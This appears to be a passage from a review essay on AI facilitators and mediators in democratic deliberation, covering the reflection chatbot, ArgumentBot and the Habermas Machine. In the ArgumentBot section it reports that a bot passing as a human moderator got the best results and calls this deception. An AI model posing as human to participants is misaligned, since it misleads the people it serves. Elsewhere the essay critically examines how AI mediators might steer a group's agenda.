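| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with disagreement | 88 groups without |
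|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot and written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection and video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The chatbot groups scored higher than both the written-reflection and video groups, while written reflection made no detectable difference. Since both kinds of reflection covered the same questions, the gain seems to have come from the conversation. The gain over the video groups was modest, at 0.23 points on a scale with a maximum of more than 13. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

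The advantage over written reflection is the less secure of the two results. It fell to 0.23, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), when the team weighted group members equally so that people who sent many messages didn't count for more.

Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped mainly where members disagreed. That is plausible, since people can't respond well to counterarguments that nobody makes. But the margin of error on the estimate for the 88 groups without disagreement includes a gain as large as the one in the divided groups. Most of those 88 groups were discussing public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

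No single category explains the gain. The chatbot groups did somewhat better than the video groups on justification, respect for counterarguments and compromise, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only one of the 21 single-category comparisons was significant, which is about the number expected by chance.

In one high-scoring message, a participant in a chatbot group accepted that live facial recognition has advantages but called it "too wide a dragnet", since police could instead get a warrant to search footage after a crime. In another, a participant suggested that people who were sick could do 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering instead of meeting the full Medicaid requirement. Low-scoring messages only stated that the writer supported or opposed the policy.

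### What the chatbot changed, and for how long

Before the discussion, people who had talked with the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did. The effects were small (d = 0.16 and 0.17). Chatbot users also reported more empathy with opponents than people who had reflected in writing.

People who wrote alone took slightly more extreme positions than the video group and rated their own understanding of the policy lower. The lower ratings may be a good sign, because people often overestimate how well they understand a policy until they try to explain it. The chatbot didn't have this effect, although its instructions suggested asking people how the policy would work step by step. The experiment had no knowledge test, so it can't show whether the chatbot users understood the policy better or were only more confident.

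The chatbot also led people to reconsider earlier. During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion. By the end, the average change was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73 to 0.79 points) and in the same direction, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. Most of the differences in empathy and understanding had disappeared by then. The chatbot therefore seems to have prepared people for the discussion without adding much to what they gained from it.

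Enríquez and colleagues summarise an experiment by Enríquez that partly fits these results. An LLM asked people to spell out the arguments for their own positions and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme because they got better at seeing other perspectives, though their arguments did not improve.

### One model as chatbot and judge

The chatbot and the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment ran on the same LLM, Google's Gemma 4, which could have biased the scores. The chatbot ended each conversation by summing up the person's view, and people may have repeated some of its phrases in the discussion. A judge running on the same model might rate those phrases highly.

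Li and colleagues checked Gemma's scores in three ways. Gemma scored every message three times, and the group totals from different runs correlated at 0.95. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the messages, and its group totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. People also rated 108 of the messages, with three raters for each. On the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma considered relevant, the raters' total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70.

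The correlation with the human raters' scores was 0.74 for level of justification, 0.49 for respect for counterarguments and 0.05 for respect for groups. The last figure does not necessarily show strong disagreement, because most messages probably got the same score for respect for groups, which leaves little variation to correlate.

These checks suggest that Gemma's totals are reasonable, but they don't test whether it scores messages from one condition slightly too high. It could do that and still agree with people across all the messages, and the bias could produce much of a 0.23-point effect. The human raters saw only 36 messages from each condition, too few to detect a difference of that size, and a second Google model may have a similar bias. A stronger test would compare the conditions using scores for all the transcripts from people or from another company's model.

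Averaging scores over messages also favours someone who puts a whole argument into one message over someone who types the same argument in three short ones. The chatbot's measured effect may therefore reflect changes in how people typed as well as in how they argued.

High scores are still better evidence of thought here than in an open forum. People wrote their messages in a live chat after their conversation with the AI had ended, so a good argument was more likely to be their own.

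It is unclear whether the method would work in an ordinary forum. Everyone in a chatbot group had used the chatbot, whereas most forum users would probably skip it. Li and colleagues suggest that sites such as Reddit could prompt users to reflect for 30 seconds before they post, but their participants had seven minutes. The researchers also stress that they designed their chatbot to be neutral and that standard commercial chatbots behave differently.

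### Stanford's automated moderator

Managing turns is simpler than questioning people about their views, and software could do it before ChatGPT existed. Stanford University runs a video platform where small groups deliberate without a human moderator. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the platform's developers wanted to run huge numbers of groups at once and thought training thousands of moderators would be too hard.

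*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the platform, on which about ten people join a video call and queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone uses uncivil language, and takes the group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against each. It leaves some decisions to the group. For example, before moving on, it polls members on whether they have covered the arguments on both sides.

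In 2021, 962 people selected to represent the US population used the platform to discuss climate and energy policy. A comparison group of 661 answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants' views changed on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly towards stronger action on climate change. On many issues, Republican support for such action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but there was almost no such link in the comparison group.

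These results show that a deliberative poll can work without human moderators, but not that the software is as good as a person, because the comparison group didn't deliberate at all. Participants also received briefing material and heard from panels of experts, which may have caused much of the change. They rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated events with human moderators, but the projects differed in other ways too, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of the moderator.

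A strict queue gives everyone a turn but makes it hard for two people to work through a disagreement. If all ten members use their 45 seconds, a round takes seven and a half minutes, and a neighbour who wants to ask the cleaner about the ring road may have to wait while several others speak about something else. A human facilitator can let two people continue for a minute and then bring in the others.

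*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment that directly compares automated and human moderators. The researchers randomly assigned 671 people to deliberate on drug policy and fuel prices in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with an automated moderator. They predicted that opinions and knowledge would change equally in all three formats, but their conference abstract gives no results. A finding of no difference may be hard to interpret, because about 22 groups in each format are too few to rule out a small difference.

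Another Finnish team used AI for more than moderation. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 experiment in which about 400 university students deliberated about AI in higher education. Some students had AI to help them learn about the topic, some had it to help them bring different viewpoints together, some had both, and some had neither. This lets the researchers separate the effects of each use on students' knowledge, attitudes and trust. Their abstract, too, describes the design but gives no findings.

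### ArgumentBot

ArgumentBot checks which arguments a group has missed, whereas Stanford's software relies on the group to judge whether it has covered them. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society about AI in healthcare and compiled their answers into a list of arguments. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed online for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, randomly picked an argument nobody had made, and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation written by the researchers. The LLM therefore didn't invent arguments or choose a side, but it could raise only arguments on the list.

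The first experiment, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants, and the second, that December, had 2,611. The bot always appeared as "Alex", but the researchers varied the rest of its label. The table shows the average number of different arguments per group, excluding the bot's messages.

| Label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
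| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |

Groups with the bot made between 5% and 13% more arguments than groups without it. The bot worked better as a moderator than as a participant. Every moderator version significantly increased the number of arguments each person made, by between 0.15 and 0.33 standard deviations. As a participant, the bot had a smaller effect in the first experiment and no detectable effect in the second. People may expect a moderator to change the subject and be more willing to follow. They may also have noticed the moderator's messages more because the platform highlighted them in orange.

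Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference, even though the topic was AI. But the moderator role had a clear advantage over the participant role only when the bot had no AI label. In the second experiment, the highest count, 17.4, came from the bot that passed as a human moderator, which is a form of deception even if the bot takes no side. The labelled moderator's count was 16.6, and the difference could be chance. The lower figure is more relevant where the law requires disclosure, as in the European Union.

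The value of the additional arguments is less clear. GPT-4o counted how many arguments from the researchers' list each person mentioned, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of comments. The bot posted three arguments from the same list in each discussion, and groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without it. The whole gain could therefore come from people repeating or answering some of the bot's suggestions. That would still be useful, because a group that responds to an argument has at least considered it.

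The count also leaves out arguments the experts had not thought of. A list for the bus debate would probably include cost and congestion but not the missing pavement. If the bot's questions had distracted the group just as the cleaner was about to mention the pavement, the count would have shown the arguments gained but not the one lost.

### Why people felt less represented

The bot did not make participation more even. Vuk and her co-authors had expected it to, because people who think they are in the minority may speak up once someone else has voiced a dissenting argument. In the second experiment, people in all four versions with a bot felt that members had a less equal chance to contribute, and in three of the four they felt the discussion was less representative. The drops were small, between 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations, and the first experiment showed only weak signs of them.

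One excerpt from the chats shows a possible reason. After a participant doubted that a chatbot would have much empathy, the bot asked whether the group had considered that AI can spot rare symptoms. Another participant took this up, and the conversation moved on to whether nurses would lose their jobs. Nobody in the excerpt answered the doubt about empathy. The five people had only ten minutes to talk, and each suggestion from the bot took up some of that time.

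The AI label can't explain the reaction, since the drop in how represented people felt was about the same with the AI moderator as with the moderator they had no reason to think was a machine (−0.19 for both). A human facilitator who interrupted with random points from a list would probably have annoyed them too.

A facilitation bot might work better if it chose arguments that connect to the current topic. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which people felt better represented when they read comments that moved gradually from views like their own to different ones. They also cite work on AI that asks about neglected aspects of a debate without supplying the arguments. For example, asking "Does anyone here use the bus at night?" would invite a cleaner who does to speak from experience, which an expert's list of arguments might not do.

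An AI system can also point people to what others have written. Behrendt and colleagues tested a module that recommends comments to users of the participation platform adhocracy+. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the module increased participation and improved users' view of the discussion without making them feel less in control. Since it adds no arguments of its own, it also leaves people's attention on one another.

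### Rewording drafts

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues ran an early test of AI help with drafting messages, using chats about gun control. The GPT-3 assistant made people feel better understood and increased what Enríquez and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, or broadly, respect for opponents' right to hold and voice their views. It did not change people's positions on gun control.

That is close to what people want from a facilitator, who should make it easier to listen without pushing the group towards an answer. But the experiment tested pairs rather than groups, and it used GPT-3, which is far behind current models. Research on newer writing aids has been less encouraging. In Röttger's experiment, AI versions of people's paragraphs made the writers seem more politically extreme, and two of Møller's four tools made comments seem less informative.

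The results may differ because the tools gave different amounts of help. An assistant that suggests a politer sentence leaves the writer to supply the reasons, whereas Röttger's models wrote whole paragraphs and Møller's least successful tools supplied information or ways to begin a reply. The Møller tool most like Argyle's assistant gave feedback on drafts and had no clear effect on how informative people found the comments.

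Rewording can also raise DQI scores for respect without changing anyone's attitude. If a man who despises his neighbour's argument accepts an AI's suggestion to begin his reply with "I see your point", the neighbour still benefits, because she is more likely to read on and respond. But a council that wanted to know whether its forum had made residents more respectful would have to ask them.

### Whether people would take part

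Participants in most of these experiments had signed up for a study, often for pay. Residents may be less willing than these participants to join a council's discussion once they hear that AI will facilitate it.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people. After each description, participants rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected of the deliberation.

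With AI, 40% of people were interested, compared with 47% without it, and 48% expected good quality, compared with 57%. People were especially wary of using AI to process information and map arguments, the tasks for which many researchers consider it most promising. They rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts. Among the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-facilitated format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

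Every participant saw both AI and human versions, which may have made the contrast more prominent than it would be in an ordinary invitation. The survey also measured stated interest, and people often skip events they said they would attend. Still, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, most people would decide whether to join an assembly from a similar short description.

Participants' experiences seem to be better than these expectations. Labeling ArgumentBot as an AI did not significantly change how people took part or rated the discussion, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In the reflection experiment, people in the chatbot condition were no more likely to drop out than others. These findings don't contradict the survey, because they come from people who had already joined, and an AI facilitator could satisfy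 them while deterring others from joining.

The kind of people who stay away matters more than the number. In the survey, AI facilitation reduced interest more among people who saw greater risks in AI, and less among those who saw more benefits or attributed human qualities to it. Suppose half the residents invited to a discussion are wary of AI, and 47% of each half would be interested if a human facilitated. Wary residents would then make up half of the interested pool. If an AI facilitator cut interest to 34% among wary residents only, overall interest would fall to about 40%, as in the survey, but the wary residents' share of the pool would fall to 42%. Organisers who balance the group by age and education would not notice, because they cannot tell from either what people think of AI.

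Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit and correct for the imbalance in who accepts, or let people choose a group with a human facilitator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also propose observing whether people accept real invitations. A council could do this cheaply by mentioning the AI facilitator in a random half of its letters and telling everyone who accepts about it before the event starts. This test would be most useful for assemblies on AI policy, such as the one Landemore and Tang propose, because residents who stayed away from an AI facilitator would often be those most worried about AI.

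## AI mediators that write a group's common statement

An AI mediator drafts a statement that as many members as possible can accept, whereas a facilitator leaves the wording to the group. Assemblies usually write such statements near the end, when members have to agree on the wording of their recommendations. A good mediator could save them a lot of time, but it could also let them skip the argument that gives the recommendations their value.

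The best-studied mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes how it works and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine imitates a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes something they might all sign, a practice called caucus mediation. Groups of up to five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One round takes about 15 minutes:

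1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words in the experiments.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. The team had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A smaller model, the *personalised reward model*, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member wrote.
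4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 so that the group has several statements to choose from.
5. Members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which members again rate and rank.
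7. Members say whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the team broke down into pairs. It gives each statement a score $r$ for each person, such that the probability of that person preferring statement A to statement B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the model expects the person to prefer A 73% of the time.

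The voting rule can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the machine has drafted three statements about evening service on bus route 14 and predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each of five residents would agree with each statement.

| Resident | Keep the full service | Run an hourly bus | Run a minibus booked by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
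| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The full service has the highest average score. The minibus's lowest score is higher than either alternative's. The hourly bus would beat either alternative three to two in a head-to-head vote. For a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine, the developers tried score-based rules, including one that maximised the average and one that considered only the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine uses only each person's ranking and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which picks the hourly bus here. If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of majorities (A beats B, which beats C) and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest majority.

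*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by the machine's designers, explains that the system uses rankings because adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate. The Schulze method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. According to the essay, in tests that removed parts of the system, this simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

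### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and there was no critique stage.

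Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated its quality higher and endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

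The machine had a modest lead over amateur mediators. A professional would probably have written better statements than a participant with brief training, and would normally have talked with the members first. The machine was more clearly ahead on speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes. It ran on a language model from 2022, so a current model trained in the same way might do better.

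The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques, but some of the statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

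### Movement towards agreement

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one and 100 if it is unanimous.

Agreement rose by 6 to 9 points on average. When one member of a group split three to two joins the majority, that group's agreement score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points would result if this happened in one group in five and the other groups didn't change. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

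In a comparison condition, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. The paper's summary describes this as people exchanging views directly, but they could not reply to one another. The experiment therefore shows that the machine brought people closer together than reading did, but it did not compare the machine with a conversation. Groups also seemed to converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI.

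Participants said their view had stayed the same in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written at the start. Some may have learned something, and others may just have found the group statement better written than what they had typed in five minutes.

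### What happens to minority views

In the main tests, members began on different sides in about 77% of rounds. The majority side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26%, so people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the team turned each text into a vector and measured its position on a line from a clear "no" to a clear "yes". If the minority's opinions average $m$ on this line and the majority's average $M$, a statement at position $g$ gives the minority a weight $w$, where

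$$g = w\,m + (1-w)\,M.$$

Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. In the revised statements, their weight rose to 0.36. On a scale where the minority is at −1 and the majority at 1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the middle.

Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence against a "tyranny of the majority", and it does show that minority critiques had an effect. But the weight measures only which way a statement leans. A statement about the bus could lean towards the cleaner's side by saying that some residents value the evening service, and still leave out the missing pavement. Researchers could check for such omissions by listing each dissenter's reasons and counting how many appear in the final text.

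### A virtual citizens' assembly

The team also recruited 200 people representative of the UK population, with help from the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies. In spring 2023 they met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. Unlike members of a typical citizens' assembly, they heard no expert testimony and had no fact-finding stage.

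Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. Every group considered the same nine questions, and separate groups moved in the same direction on five of them.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
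| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Only the shifts on prisons and asylum remained significant after a strict correction for testing nine questions. The assembly also had no control group that answered the survey twice without deliberating.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that groups moved in the same direction because deliberation helped shared perspectives emerge, but the use of one model may also have steered them all. To test for this, they checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards "yes" moved further towards "yes", and found no significant link (p = 0.15). The test could have missed a subtler influence, because LLMs tend to give the same few reasons for a position. About 40 groups may have read much the same case for shorter prison sentences, even if no statement leaned further than its group's opinions did.

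### Dynamic Deliberation

An AI mediator can also work between rounds of discussion, whereas the Habermas Machine replaces the discussion. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, tests a procedure called Dynamic Deliberation on an online platform. After each round, an AI drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them. The AI then proposes a focus for the next round, meant to refine and extend any emerging agreement. For example, if most residents agreed that hospital staff need a way home at night, it might suggest discussing whether an hourly bus or a minibus would serve them better.

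The paper reports more nuanced conversations, and participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views, which is encouraging because they are the most likely to reject a compromise written by a machine. Their opinions didn't necessarily become more moderate, though. The effects may have been strongest for them because their usual online arguments had the most room for improvement.

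Choosing the next topic also lets the AI influence the agenda. A system that looks for emerging agreement may steer a group away from its deepest dispute, such as whether to raise council tax, even if that is what the group most needs to discuss.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would limit AI to discovering consensus among positions that people have written, for example by showing them that others share their view. It warns that an AI that generates consensus statements may replace deliberation. *Agora* avoids this problem by having people write the statement. They draft a policy, hear the views of people it would affect, and get feedback from an AI on how much support to expect. In a small randomised experiment with 44 students, those with the full version reported understanding other perspectives better, and their statements acknowledged those perspectives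 more. The students also practised writing a common statement themselves, which the Habermas Machine does for its users.

### Participants who never talk to one another

The most basic objection to the Habermas Machine is that its users don't deliberate. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that they act at only four moments, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, and always in private. They can't defend their own arguments or question each other's. In the debate about the bus, a neighbour who thinks the hospital should take its staff home could not say so to the cleaner, who would learn of his objection only if the machine included it in a statement.

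The designers reply that privacy stops anyone from dominating the discussion and may make people more candid, because others can't judge them. That would help a cleaner who is afraid of her employer. They also regard live discussion as a separate stage that human moderators or other tools could run. But they concede that caucus mediation does little to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, which a group may need to carry out what it agreed. The objection is therefore strong when the machine replaces a discussion, but much weaker when it drafts a statement after one.

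Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine makes agreement compulsory, since it always ends with a group statement and never with a finding that two positions can't be reconciled. In his reading, Habermas requires only that people be open to agreement, and any conclusion they reach can still be challenged. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an article in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Habermas himself said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and appeared to be using his name for promotion. Google DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use the name again.

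Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement need not express a single view. It could record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, which would be useful to a council. But the machine picks the statement with the highest predicted support, and its developers have not shown that it would choose a frank account of a deadlock over a vague statement that offends nobody.

### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

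Joshua Cohen, the theorist of public reasoning, and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises their concern that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design and saw it as more objective than it was. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs". In the bus example, three reasonable rules picked three different statements. Changing the model's settings would also change which statement seemed most representative.

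Giving every member equal weight is another such choice. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to it in the title of their paper, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Under equal weighting, the cleaner, who would have to walk home, counts as much as a resident who never takes the bus. But elections also weight people equally, and to weight them unequally, someone would have to decide how much each person's stake was worth.

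The designers' best reply is that the voting rule is explicit, so organisers can publish, debate and replace it, whereas a human mediator's sense of fairness is harder to inspect. Members also vote on the finalists, although only the machine compares all the candidate statements. The essay concedes that the system's language models remain opaque, and proposes showing people the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

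None of this establishes why participants trusted the statements. They knew that an algorithm had written them, but that knowledge may not have affected their trust. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, labeling the chatbot as AI did not change how much it persuaded people, whereas showing them its instructions halved its effect. A similar experiment could tell half the groups which statement would have won under another rule, and test whether those groups endorsed the winner less.

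### Agreement and shared reasoning

Even when the procedure is fully understood and well-founded, people can like a statement without having reasoned together. Five residents could all endorse "Evening transport should be safe and affordable" while each meant something different by it and knew nothing about the others' reasons.

The designers aim for "common ground", which is more limited than shared reasoning. They use the term in a sense from linguistics, meaning propositions that people accept for a conversation without necessarily believing them. On this view, the statement is material for further discussion, not a decision. Tessler and colleagues also found evidence that people's endorsements reflected more than politeness. The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the initial positions of the rest of their group.

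People can move towards the group through good reasoning or through conformity. In the earlier example, Asha cared about night workers and Carol about the budget, and they ranked the bus options accordingly. If a well-written statement led Carol to adopt Asha's ranking without changing what she cared about, the group would agree more, but its score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) would fall because her preferences would no longer follow from her reasons. Readers can't tell this kind of change from real learning using the published results.

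### Participation, equality and quality

The designers' larger argument concerns what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, in which democratic procedures struggle to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once. A mass vote achieves the first two. Online forums let many people discuss an issue, but organised groups can dominate them. Deliberative polls combine equality with careful discussion but include few people.

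The essay argues that AI mediation could ease this trade-off, because an LLM can read a thousand opinions and a human mediator can't. To make the result easier to check, the designers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

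Working in stages could let a minority view win. If each statement simply followed the majority, a view held by six people at six tables in each of six clusters would win, although only 216 of the 1,000 residents held it. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than that, and random seating would make such a pattern unlikely, but a campaign that could choose where its supporters sit might arrange it. An argument known to one person could also be lost in any of the three rounds of summarising.

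The designers acknowledge several limitations. They have tested groups of no more than five, and statements for larger groups might be bland. The reward model could predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, in effect miscounting their votes. Participants could misstate their opinions to sway the result. The machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. No one knows whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the outcome, or who should train and run the system.

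Some evidence suggests that the AI mediator supports equality, at least in small groups, and the plan for participation is plausible. The case for deliberative quality is the weakest, because Tessler and colleagues measured people's opinions of the statements and their positions on the issue, but not what they had learned or how well their reasons fitted their preferences.

### A test of outcome quality

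A direct test would have the same groups deliberate with and without the mediator. Suppose a council recruits 100 groups of six and gives each group two local issues, the evening bus and library opening hours. Separate coin tosses decide which issue a group handles with the mediator and which issue comes first. Every group gets the same briefing and equal time for both issues. Members discuss one issue with a human facilitator and write their own statement, while for the other they talk and then work from the mediator's drafts.

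Members would take the DRI survey and a knowledge test before and after each issue, and again some months later. They would also write down the best reason given by someone who disagreed with them, and that person would say whether they had described it accurately. Comparing each group with itself controls for differences between groups, and varying the order helps show whether lessons from one issue carried over to the next.

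If members liked the mediator's statements more but gained no more in knowledge or on the DRI, the mediator would be useful for drafting and saving time. If they agreed more but their DRI gain was smaller, it would have increased agreement but held back the improvement in their reasoning. To test Palomo Hernández's objection, the council could add groups that only write to the mediator and never talk.

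Recruiting enough people is feasible, since Tessler and colleagues had 349 groups in their main tests alone. But members could not talk to one another in any condition, and the before-and-after survey covered their positions but not the considerations behind them.
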